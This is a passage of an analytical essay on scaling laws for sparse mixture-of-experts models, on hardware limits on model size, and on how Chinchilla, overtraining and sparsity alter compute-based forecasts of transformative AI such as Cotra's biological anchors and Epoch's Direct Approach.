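Suppose a developer always keeps the same share f of the parameters active. The compute budget is then C = 6fND, where N is the total parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. Because f reduces every model's compute by the same proportion, it cancels when one minimizes the loss, and Chinchilla's condition for the best split between parameters and tokens still holds.

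With the same constants as in dense models, the best ratio would be about 20 tokens per total parameter if quality depended only on the total count, or about 20 tokens per active parameter if it depended only on the active count.

Both views have some support. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derived upper limits on a sparse model's error in which the active count takes the place of a dense model's size. By this theory, training data should grow with the active count. But the limits describe the worst case for a simplified class of models, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki notes that real models can do better when their experts specialise. Recall of obscure facts, however, follows the total count. Quality therefore probably depends on both counts, in which case neither ratio can be compared with 20.

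Sparse models need a standard fitted to sparse models, and the experiments by Wan and colleagues provide one. They trained more than 670 of them on budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and found that the best number of training tokens was

D = 22.9 × C^0.456.

At their largest budget, this gives 51 billion tokens, or 5.9 billion FLOP per token. At 6 to 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, the best model has 0.74 to 0.99 billion active parameters, or 51 to 68 tokens per active parameter. Their best models had roughly 18 to 25 total parameters per active parameter, so the optimum is only 2 to 4 tokens per total parameter.

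By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 is overtrained by a factor of 6 to 8 on active parameters and 6 to 11 on total parameters. Kimi K2 is also overtrained by both measures. The contradictory readings arose from applying a dense model's ratio to sparse models.

The size of the factor is very uncertain at the scale of real products. In Wan's formula, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters falls as the budget grows. The formula gives a ratio of 23 to 30 at DeepSeek-V3's budget, but that budget is 11,000 times the largest one tested. The earlier forum estimate was about 220 for a somewhat sparser model. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore be overtrained by a factor of about 2 to 17.

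### How sparse should a model be?

In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues, most of them at Apple, looked for the best degree of sparsity at a fixed training budget. They defined sparsity as the share of experts that stay idle for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 is 97% sparse by this measure, but only 94.5% of its parameters are idle, because every token uses the attention part and the shared expert.

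The researchers trained models of different sizes and sparsities at several compute budgets and fitted a surface to the losses. Sparser models had lower losses at every budget. As sparsity increased, the best total parameter count rose and the best active parameter count fell. Their explanation is that the extra parameters give the model more capacity, while the lower active count leaves compute for more training tokens.

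The result is different if memory limits the total parameter count. With a fixed total, raising the sparsity leaves fewer active parameters, and eventually the model does too little computation per token. The loss is then lowest at some intermediate sparsity. This best sparsity is higher for larger models, because a large model with many active parameters would use up the training compute budget after too few tokens.

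The paper is inconsistent about how this optimum changes with the compute budget. In one passage, the best sparsity for a fixed total parameter count falls as compute grows, but in the closing summary it rises. The first version fits the paper's reasoning better, since a developer with more compute can use more active parameters and still train on enough text.

Models with the same loss did about equally well on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, whatever their sparsity, but denser models did better on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that sparse models do too little computing per token for such tasks. In their experiments, sparse models gained more from writing out their reasoning than dense models with a similar number of active parameters did.

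Their calculation covered FLOP only and left out memory and communication between chips. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, added these costs. The three researchers, who work at Amazon, first trained about 150 sparse models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They measured sparsity S as the share of idle parameters and fitted this formula:

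L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ × N^γ × G^η).

N is the total number of parameters, and G is the number of experts needed to match the width of one ordinary feed-forward layer, so a higher G means smaller experts. The first three terms have the same form as Chinchilla's formula, and the last two are penalties that grow as the active share 1−S shrinks.

Despite these penalties, the loss at a fixed FLOP budget kept falling as sparsity rose to about 98%, the highest level the formula covers. A sparser model leaves room in the budget for more total parameters or more text, which outweighs the penalties until S gets very close to 100%. Smaller experts also lowered the loss up to G = 4, but the measured loss stopped improving at G = 8.

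The results changed when Sarkar and colleagues fixed the number of chips and days instead of the number of FLOPs. Sparse models use chips less efficiently because the chips must exchange more data and calculate in smaller pieces. In a simulation with 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest. The design with the smallest experts took 2.7 times as long as the one with the largest.

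In the paper's main example, a developer has 256 of NVIDIA's B200 chips for 20 days. The best design found has 14.5 billion active parameters and about 330 billion in total. Each layer has 96 experts, and the router chooses two of them. The model trains on 98 tokens per active parameter and achieves only 12% of the chips' peak speed. A denser design with 32 experts would get 58% more useful FLOP out of the same chips but end with a higher loss.

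When the search was repeated for 128 to 1,024 chips and for periods of 10 to 40 days, the best sparsity stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%, with no clear trend. This corresponds to 12 to 27 total parameters for each active one. DeepSeek-V3, with 18, and Kimi K3, with 27, are in this range, and Kimi K2, with 32, is a little above it.

The main example needs about 150 times as much compute as the largest run behind the formula, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues tested the method by training four models with 66 to 250 billion total parameters on 64 chips, and correctly predicted their order in chip efficiency. At equal FLOP, a model with 126 billion parameters was ahead of one with 250 billion for most of training, but at equal hardware time the larger model took the lead towards the end. The differences were small enough to be noise, so this result only weakly supports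 the method. The study leaves out the cost of serving the finished model.

### How much freedom do designers have?

A model's loss rises very little when its ratio of total to active parameters is moderately off the best value. Wan and colleagues fixed the number of experts at 288, with 8 active, and varied the ratio from 12 to 30 at six budgets. The loss was almost the same for ratios between 18 and 25. A designer can therefore raise the total by nearly 40% within that range, at a constant active count, with little effect on the model's quality.

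This does not contradict the finding that sparser models do better, because Wan's team varied something else. Abnar's and Sarkar's teams could add experts. With the number of experts fixed, the ratio depends only on how the active parameters are divided between the experts and the rest of the network:

N_total/N_active = 1 + r × (289/9 − 1).

Here r is the share of active parameters that belong to experts. The counts of 289 and 9 each include one shared expert. The flat region runs from r = 55% to r = 77%. Above 77%, too few active parameters are probably left for attention. In DeepSeek-V3, r is 62%.

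The paper's main finding is that as models grow, designers have more freedom to choose the network's width (the length of the list u) at fixed total and active parameter counts. Because the total is held fixed, the finding doesn't give them more freedom to choose it.

### What limits the total

If only FLOP mattered, developers could keep adding experts. In practice they run into limits of memory, communication and batch size.

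Memory is the simplest limit. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each and come in servers of eight. One server holds 640 gigabytes, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up at one byte each, and the provider also needs memory for users' conversations.

Communication becomes a problem once the experts are on different chips. In every layer, each token's list of numbers has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. During training, DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Connections within a server carried 160 gigabytes per second, but those between servers carried only 50, so DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers. Even so, communication would have taken about as long as the calculations, so the engineers scheduled the two to run at the same time. This tied up 20 of the 132 processing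 units on each chip.

In a dense model, all the tokens the chips process at once, called the batch, share each read of the parameters from memory. In DeepSeek-V3, a routed expert gets on average 8 of every 256 tokens, or one in 32, so the batch must be 32 times as large for the same number of tokens to share each read. DeepSeek reported that each expert usually handled at most 256 tokens at a time when generating text, and that reading memory was still the bottleneck. For every expert to get 256 tokens, the system must process about 8,200 at once. Each conversation normally produces one token at a time, so this requires thousands of simultaneous conversations. Doubling the number of experts without using more of them per token would double this requirement. Very sparse models therefore suit large providers better than someone running a model for a few users.

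### Did rack memory set the size of recent models?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, has argued that memory in linked server racks set the size of the models that companies served in 2025 and 2026. In his view, a model runs best when it fits in the memory of a group of chips with very fast connections. For years such a group was usually a server with eight NVIDIA chips, but the company's newer racks connect 72. The table shows how many parameters would fill the memory of each group, using the 141 gigabytes that Abnar and colleagues give for an H200 and the 179 gigabytes that Sarkar and colleagues allow for a B200.

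| Linked chips | Memory | Parameters at 8 bits each | Parameters at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H800 | 0.64 terabytes | 0.64 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 8 H200 | 1.1 terabytes | 1.1 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| 8 B200 | 1.4 terabytes | 1.4 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| 72 chips with the memory of a B200 | 12.9 terabytes | 12.9 trillion | 25.8 trillion |

The timing fits the argument. GPT-4 was slow and expensive, and if it had 1.8 trillion parameters, it needed at least three servers with 80-gigabyte chips even at 8 bits. GPT-4o, estimated at 200 to 390 billion parameters, would fit into one such server. Kimi K2, from July 2025, would nearly fill a server with eight H200 chips at 8 bits. Kimi K3, released a year later with 2.8 trillion parameters, would leave almost no memory for conversations on eight B200 chips even at 4 bits, but it fits easily into a 72-chip rack.

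However, a model can be larger than the memory of one linked group. Two H800 servers could have held DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest installation DeepSeek used for generating text had 40 servers with 320 chips. Each chip held only one expert per layer, so it had few parameters to read, although tokens had to travel between servers over slower connections. Using more than one group can evidently be worthwhile for a sparse model with many users.

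The published sizes are also far below what a rack can hold. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 22% of the memory in a 72-chip rack. Training may limit model size more than memory does. A model of 12.9 trillion parameters with DeepSeek-V3's sparsity, trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, would need 285 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the largest known training run. A sparser model trained on less text would need much less compute, so this does not rule out models that fill a rack.

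Nesov's argument better explains when models with several trillion parameters became practical to serve than why developers chose the sizes they did. The open-weight models are an imperfect test, because most of the largest come from Chinese companies, and American export rules restrict those companies' access to NVIDIA's best hardware. The leading closed models would be a better test, but their sizes are secret. Li's revised interval for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, which is consistent with a model that fills a rack or one that uses about a tenth of it.

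## What did the shift do to forecasts anchored on the size of the brain?

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to predict when advanced AI will arrive based partly on model size. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

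Most of her estimate depends on a parameter count derived from the human brain. The Chinchilla result and the move to smaller and sparser models both affect her calculation, but people who used it disagreed about how.

### Six anchors

Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much compute had gone into "training" it. That question has several readings, so she used six anchors, each with its own estimate and weight. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives these figures:

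| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | not used |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10^32 | 15% | from the brain's computing rate |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | from the brain's computing rate |
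| Neural network, long horizon | The same, 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% | from the brain's computing rate |
| Genome | Brain-like computing rate, very long horizon | 10^33 | 10% | bytes in the human genome |
| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | not used |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Anchors that use a parameter count have 75% of the weight, including 65% for those that derive the count from the brain's computing rate.

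For the second half of the calculation, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The calculation gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

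### From the brain to a training budget

The neural network anchors reach their totals in six steps.

1. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, a figure based on a study by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy.
2. The model needs ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". The factor of ten, as Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains, allows for artificial networks being less efficient than brains. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words.
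3. The model has as many parameters as is typical of a neural network with that computing rate.
4. The amount of training data grows as the parameter count to the power 0.8. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 10^11.2 data points, or 158 billion, so D = 10^11.2 × (N/10^12)^0.8.
5. Each data point takes H subjective seconds. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.
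6. Total compute is C = 10^16 × H × D.

In a comment on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), a reader gives the median data requirement in her report as 22 trillion data points. That corresponds to about 480 trillion parameters by the formula in step 4. This is nearly five times the 100 trillion that NVIDIA's chief executive expected by 2023, and 170 times the size of Kimi K3.

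| Horizon | Middle of the range | Compute from the six steps | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 7 × 10^30 | 10^32 |
| Medium | 9 hours | 7 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1 year | 7 × 10^36 | 10^37 |

Cotra adjusted each estimate based on what existing AI systems could do, which probably explains most of the difference between the last two columns.

She considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds. The parameter count seemed like one of the more certain steps by comparison.

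### What Chinchilla changed

Cotra based the exponent of 0.8 largely on the work of Kaplan and colleagues. Her figure is close to their finding that the data needed to avoid overfitting grows as N^0.74. She did not use their compute-optimal split, under which data would grow only as N^0.37, so she already expected data to grow much faster than developers of the time were planning for.

Chinchilla's law raises the exponent to 1. Since the model's computing rate is proportional to N, total compute grows as N^2 instead of N^1.8. A model 100,000 times as large as an existing one therefore needs 10 billion times the compute instead of 1 billion, ten times what Cotra's report implied. At the rates of progress she assumed, a factor of ten delays the forecast date by a few years.

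That calculation starts from an existing model and changes only the slope. One LessWrong user, who had built a replica of the neural network anchor, also changed the starting level and got a much larger effect. The user raised the mean of the replica's exponent from 0.8 to 1 and reduced its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1. The user also raised the data needed for a model with 1 trillion parameters from a median of 158 billion data points to 21.2 trillion tokens, the figure given in the Chinchilla paper. Together, the two changes raised the median compute requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 300. The 5th percentile rose by about 2 orders of magnitude and the 95th by about 3.5.

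Most of this increase comes from the change from 158 billion to 21.2 trillion, a factor of 134, or 2.1 orders of magnitude. For a model of 480 trillion parameters, the steeper exponent adds only another factor of 3.4. The recalculation also treats each token as a data point, although Cotra's shortest horizon, one subjective second, covers about five tokens. Allowing for that would reduce the increase by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude.

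Cotra's original exponent was also a broad guess, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. That distribution gives a 16% chance of a value of 1 or more, so her model already included futures in which data grows as fast as Chinchilla's law implies. For this reason, one participant in an early discussion of Chinchilla withdrew part of his claim that the paper mattered for her forecast.

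### Fixed size or fixed performance

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario had predicted fairly small models, objected that the Chinchilla result should shorten timelines. It showed developers how to reach any given level of performance with less compute than they had thought necessary, and it would be odd if that made advanced AI arrive later.

Both sides had the arithmetic right but disagreed about what to hold fixed. An example with 1 trillion parameters shows the difference. The losses below come from the Chinchilla formula with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, again counting each data point as a token.

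| | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's data rule | 1 trillion | 158 billion | 9.5 × 10^23 | 2.015 |
| Chinchilla, same size | 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.877 |
| Chinchilla, same loss | 37 billion | 700 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 | 2.015 |

Chinchilla raises the compute required for transformative AI 134-fold if transformative AI needs a certain number of parameters, but cuts the compute to a sixth and the model size to a twenty-seventh if it needs a certain loss. Cotra's method fixes the size, because it starts from the brain's computing rate. It therefore estimates when a model of that size will become affordable, without accounting for improvements in cheaper models before then.

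Fixing the size makes sense if the brain is roughly the best size for the amount it learns, but there is reason to doubt that it is. A person of 32 has lived for about a billion seconds. At reading speed, that is some 5 billion tokens, or one for every 27,000 of the brain's 125 trillion synapses, whereas Chinchilla's rule calls for 20 tokens per parameter. Several people in these discussions suggested that evolution faced different trade-offs from an AI developer. To double its data, an animal needs a childhood twice as long, with more chances to die before it reproduces, while a larger brain mainly needs more food. A developer pays the same for twice the data as for twice the parameters. If evolution used less data and compensated with a larger brain, a much smaller network could match the brain given enough text.

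The comparison has several weaknesses. Sight and the other senses deliver far more than five tokens' worth of information per second, even if much of it is redundant. Evolution may also count as an earlier stage of training, in which case the brain has had an enormous amount of data. One commenter on Cotra's update argued that larger networks learn more from each new example, and that learning quickly may be the ability that matters. A small model trained on the whole internet might then match a person on familiar tasks but learn new ones slowly. People also choose what to study next, which Chinchilla's experiments did not allow for.

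These objections make it hard to say how large a human-level network would be, but they do not justify the figure of 2.5 orders of magnitude. That figure assumes that a network that computes at the brain's rate would need as much data per parameter as a text model does, and the brain is a counterexample. Kokotajlo's reading of Chinchilla is better, since developers pay for performance and have no reason to aim for a particular size.

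### How Cotra revised her forecast

Cotra kept her method in her 2022 update. She counted Chinchilla among the reasons for a later date, because she had fixed the model's size first and a model of that size now needed more training data. She still moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised the probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that she lowered her bar for calling a model "transformative". In 2020 she imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help build better ones. A model for one field can be smaller than a model for all of them, so this change reduced her estimate of the size required.

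She also put more weight on simply scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. Their horizon is about 1 subjective second, compared with an average of about 32 in her short-horizon anchor, which lowers the compute required by 1.5 orders of magnitude. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Together, the shorter horizon and the corrected price of compute would have almost exactly cancelled the full Chinchilla correction for a forecaster who had accepted it and moved from the short-horizon anchor to the language-model one.

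Cotra acknowledged that her method depended on estimates of the brain's computation and gave little information about what models would be able to do in the near term, but she did not abandon it. In *AI Timelines*, a later written dialogue with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, she and Kokotajlo were still using a compute-based model, with her report as an example.

### Overtraining and sparse models break the chain

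Chinchilla changed the numbers in steps 3 and 4 of Cotra's calculation, but each model size still had one right amount of training data. Developers have since stopped choosing the amount of data by model size. Meta, for example, trained its 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on about the same amount of text.

Overtraining raises the same issue as Chinchilla did. If the model must have 480 trillion parameters, training it on 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20 multiplies the compute by 20. But developers overtrain so that they can build a smaller model instead. At fixed performance, overtraining Llama 3 70B multiplied its training compute by 1.7, which is only 0.2 orders of magnitude. Overtraining also makes the model in Cotra's forecast less likely to appear, because a company that expects heavy use has a reason to keep its model's computing rate well below the brain's.

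Sparse designs affect step 3, which turns a computing rate into a parameter count. The rate gives the total count for a dense language model but only the active parameters for a sparse one. The table compares four models with the brain on computing rate and parameter count. It assumes 4.7 tokens per subjective second, a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and 125 trillion synapses.

| Model | FLOP per subjective second | Share of the brain's rate | Total parameters as a share of synapses |
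|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020, dense) | 1.6 × 10^12 | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024, dense) | 3.8 × 10^12 | 0.38% | 0.32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024, sparse) | 3.5 × 10^11 | 0.03% | 0.54% |
| Kimi K3 (2026, sparse) | 9.7 × 10^11 | 0.10% | 2.2% |

Comparing a dense model with the brain by total parameters gives almost the same result as comparing them by computing rate, but for Kimi K3 the two results differ by a factor of 23. In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that models like GPT-3 would come within range of the human brain if they grew another 100 to 1,000 times. K3 is a far better model than GPT-3 and is 16 times closer to the brain in total parameters, but it is slightly further away in computing rate.

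Either total or active parameters could be the counterpart of synapses. A synapse stores some of what the brain has learned even when it is inactive, and language models' recall of obscure facts increases with total parameters. But Cotra's calculation starts from the brain's computing rate, which corresponds to active parameters. The brain may be more like a sparse network than a dense one, because most neurons are inactive at any given moment. In that case, an equivalent network would have to match both the brain's storage and its computing rate, with far more total parameters than active ones.

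The choice also affects the data requirement. With K3's ratio of 27 total parameters to each active one, a network with 480 trillion active parameters would have 13 quadrillion in total. If training data should grow in proportion to the total, the required compute rises by another factor of 27, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it stays the same if data should grow with the active count. The experiments on sparse models do not show which is right, because the models tested were many orders of magnitude smaller.

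Long reasoning complicates even the comparison of computing rates. A model with as many active parameters as K3 that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer uses about 10^15 FLOP for each second's worth of answer, which is Cotra's figure for the brain. She used that rate as a guide to the size of the network, but a developer can now raise the compute behind an answer without adding parameters.

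### The larger error was in the rate of progress

None of this explains why Cotra's median now looks late to many forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander mostly blames her forecast of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. According to his figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while she expected 3.6-fold. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency roughly tripled each year.

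Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, since researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a task nobody has yet accomplished. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any of the other three main parts.

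Her adjustment was only a small part of the mistake. A halving time of 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, so using the study's figure unadjusted would have closed less than a third of the gap between 30% and 200% (on a logarithmic scale). The rest came from relying on image classifiers. Alexander says later research found much slower progress on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers had already made the simple improvements, than on hard ones. In the short-horizon anchor, Cotra also limited the total gain from algorithms to about two orders of magnitude by 2100. At threefold a year, the field would reach that limit in a little over four years.

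Alexander took his numbers from John Crox's review of a related model, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). That model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023, extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. The review gives a growth rate of about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original. The difference between 10.7 and 12 is unimportant, but 2.5 is well below Alexander's 3.6. Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 also give about 2.4. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the actual growth in physical compute, so he may have mixed up two entries, or included the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025. If the lower figure is right, the forecast error was larger than he reports.

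The table compares this with the Chinchilla correction. Alexander describes Cotra's forecast as a matter of crossing twelve orders of magnitude, and the table shows how long that would take from 2020 at a constant rate, with and without the extra 2.5 orders of magnitude.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 12 orders of magnitude | 14.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2050 | 2056 |
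| 3.6-fold | 2042 | 2046 |
| 10.7-fold | 2032 | 2034 |

Changing the assumed growth rate moves the forecast date by 10 to 18 years. The full Chinchilla correction moves it by only 2 to 6 years, and less when growth is faster. The calculation leaves out the weights on the anchors and the limits to spending, but it reproduces Cotra's median of 2050 at a growth rate of 2.5.

In a similar test, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put forecasts of compute prices, spending and algorithmic progress from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model and left the brain-based steps unchanged. With the median answers of the superforecasters (people with a strong record in such tournaments), the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with about 46% by 2050 in Cotra's version. Some of those inputs were already inaccurate by 2023.

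The medians of the short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, so choosing one over the other moves a forecast by nearly 13 years at 2.5-fold annual growth and about 5 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor hardly matters, because the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the average of them all. He is right about the average, but it does not reflect how far apart the anchors are.

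He considers the shortest horizon ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not transformative. This confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. Language models learn mostly from predicting one token at a time, and their success at hour-long tasks suggests, if anything, that training on short horizons can teach a model to do long tasks. No developer is known to have used anything near the 10^32 FLOP of the short-horizon anchor, so nobody has tested it.

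### What Crox put in place of the brain

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. But the review itself reaches that date only with a second change.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | around 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

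Crox then allowed for a slowdown in growth and considered several scenarios, with dates from 2026 to 2035 and a mean of 2030.

In the second change, Crox started from what existing systems could do instead of from the brain. Davidson's original requirement was 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, between Cotra's medium- and long-horizon anchors. Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and put their effective compute at around 10^27 FLOP. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five, which brings the requirement to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's original figure.

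Overtraining and sparsity affect this requirement only through the estimate of current models' compute, because the requirement does not depend on synapses or on the right amount of data per parameter. Crox calculated the compute of Llama 3.1 405B from its published size and data, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 he used prices as a stand-in for parameter counts. A threefold error in the price-based estimates would shift the date by about five months at 12-fold annual growth.

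Crox's guess of 2.5% is much less certain. He considered anything from 1% to 10% possible and called this the more debatable of his two changes. The six orders of magnitude are also uncertain, and Davidson derived them partly from how animals' behaviour varies with brain size, so the calculation still depends somewhat on biology.

### How much of the progress was the shift itself?

Moving from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's and using a good sparse design are both algorithmic improvements, because each gives a lower loss for the same compute. The shift that moved models away from the size of the brain may therefore have produced part of the progress that made Cotra's forecast too slow.

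The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an estimate of the first part. For each model, the table shows the least compute that would reach its predicted loss, and how many months of algorithmic progress would give the same saving if algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Model | Compute used (FLOP) | Least compute for the same loss | Saving | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 times | 5 |
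| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.0 times | 8 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 9.5 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 2.8 times | 11 |
| Hypothetical 38-trillion-parameter model, following Kaplan | 5.0 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 12 times | 27 |

Chinchilla was worth less than a year of progress compared with the models developers had built, but more than two years compared with those they would have built by following Kaplan's law up to today's budgets. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the choice between them affects the answer more than any uncertainty in the constants. Overtraining later gave up some of the saving in training compute to make models that take less compute to run. For Llama 3 70B, it raised training compute by a factor of 1.7, which is about as large as the whole gain from Chinchilla for GPT-3.

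The gain from sparsity is harder to estimate. For DeepSeek-V3, it would be 18-fold if sparse models were as good as dense ones with the same total parameter count, and zero if they were only as good as dense ones with the same active parameter count. A rough rule of thumb treats a sparse model as equivalent to a dense one whose size is the geometric mean of the sparse model's total and active parameter counts. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 158 billion parameters, which implies a 4.3-fold gain, or 16 months of progress.

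Multiplying the factor of 2.0 for Gopher by the 4.3 for DeepSeek-V3 gives a combined compute saving of about ninefold. Threefold progress each year compounds to a factor of 243 between 2020 and 2025, so the shift would account for about two of those five years. This estimate could easily be wrong by a year in either direction. Without the two changes, algorithms would still have become nearly twice as efficient each year, a much faster gain than the 30% a year that Cotra assumed. Developers could switch to Chinchilla's ratio only once, so a forecaster who extends the threefold rate beyond 2025 is assuming new improvements of similar size.

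## How did overtraining affect forecasts of required compute and of running out of training data?

Epoch AI used the compute-optimal rule in two forecasts, one of how much compute would be enough to imitate human work and one of when developers will run out of human-written text. Overtraining barely changes the first forecast. In theory, it moves the date in the second up to three years earlier, but the training sets that developers have disclosed do not show this happening.

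### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to estimate the compute for transformative AI without reference to the human brain. Its "Direct Approach" assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model is at least as competent as the scientist. A model could be competent without writing like a person, so the compute needed for imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. The calculation has five steps.

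1. Split the model's loss into E, taken to be the true unpredictability of human text, and the reducible loss A/N^α + B/D^β.
2. Treat the reducible loss as evidence. It equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets about whether a person or the model wrote a text. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence has reached odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The judge is wrong one time in ten, so the average net evidence is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76.
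3. Multiply by a slowdown factor s, because people notice less than an ideal judge. The number of tokens a human judge needs is then k = 1.76 × s / (reducible loss).
4. Choose a k long enough for the work in question, and solve for the loss.
5. Find the least compute that reaches this loss, using the compute-optimal N and D.

By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.156. An ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to distinguish its text from a human's, and a person with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 600. According to *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens a judge needs, but it takes about 50 times the compute.

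Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses this to make a forecast. An internal poll gave a median slowdown of 53 and an 80% interval for k of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with the length of a scientific paper as a guide. The interval's logarithmic midpoint is about 21,000 tokens, which requires a reducible loss of 0.0044. With the central constants in Epoch's model, reaching this loss takes at least 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

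Epoch then lowered the requirement, because 5 × 10^34 FLOP was an upper bound and it wanted a best guess. On a logarithmic scale, it reduced the distance between 10^25 FLOP and the upper bound to five sevenths of its original size, which gave a requirement of about 10^32 FLOP. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett also centred his estimate on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. Epoch's model combined the lower requirement with trends in spending, chips and algorithms, and gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch presented these numbers as an extrapolation, not as its overall view.

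### Does overtraining break the bound?

Only step 5 assumes compute-optimal training. The table shows how the requirement changes if a developer departs from the best ratio but still has to reach a reducible loss of 0.0044.

| Constants and training ratio | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 2023 constants, optimal ratio | 1.8 × 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^18 | 5.0 × 10^34 |
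| Corrected constants, optimal ratio | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^32 |
| Corrected constants, 20 times the optimal ratio | 6.7 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 5.9 × 10^32 |
| Corrected constants, 100 times the optimal ratio | 4.8 × 10^14 | 5.3 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^33 |

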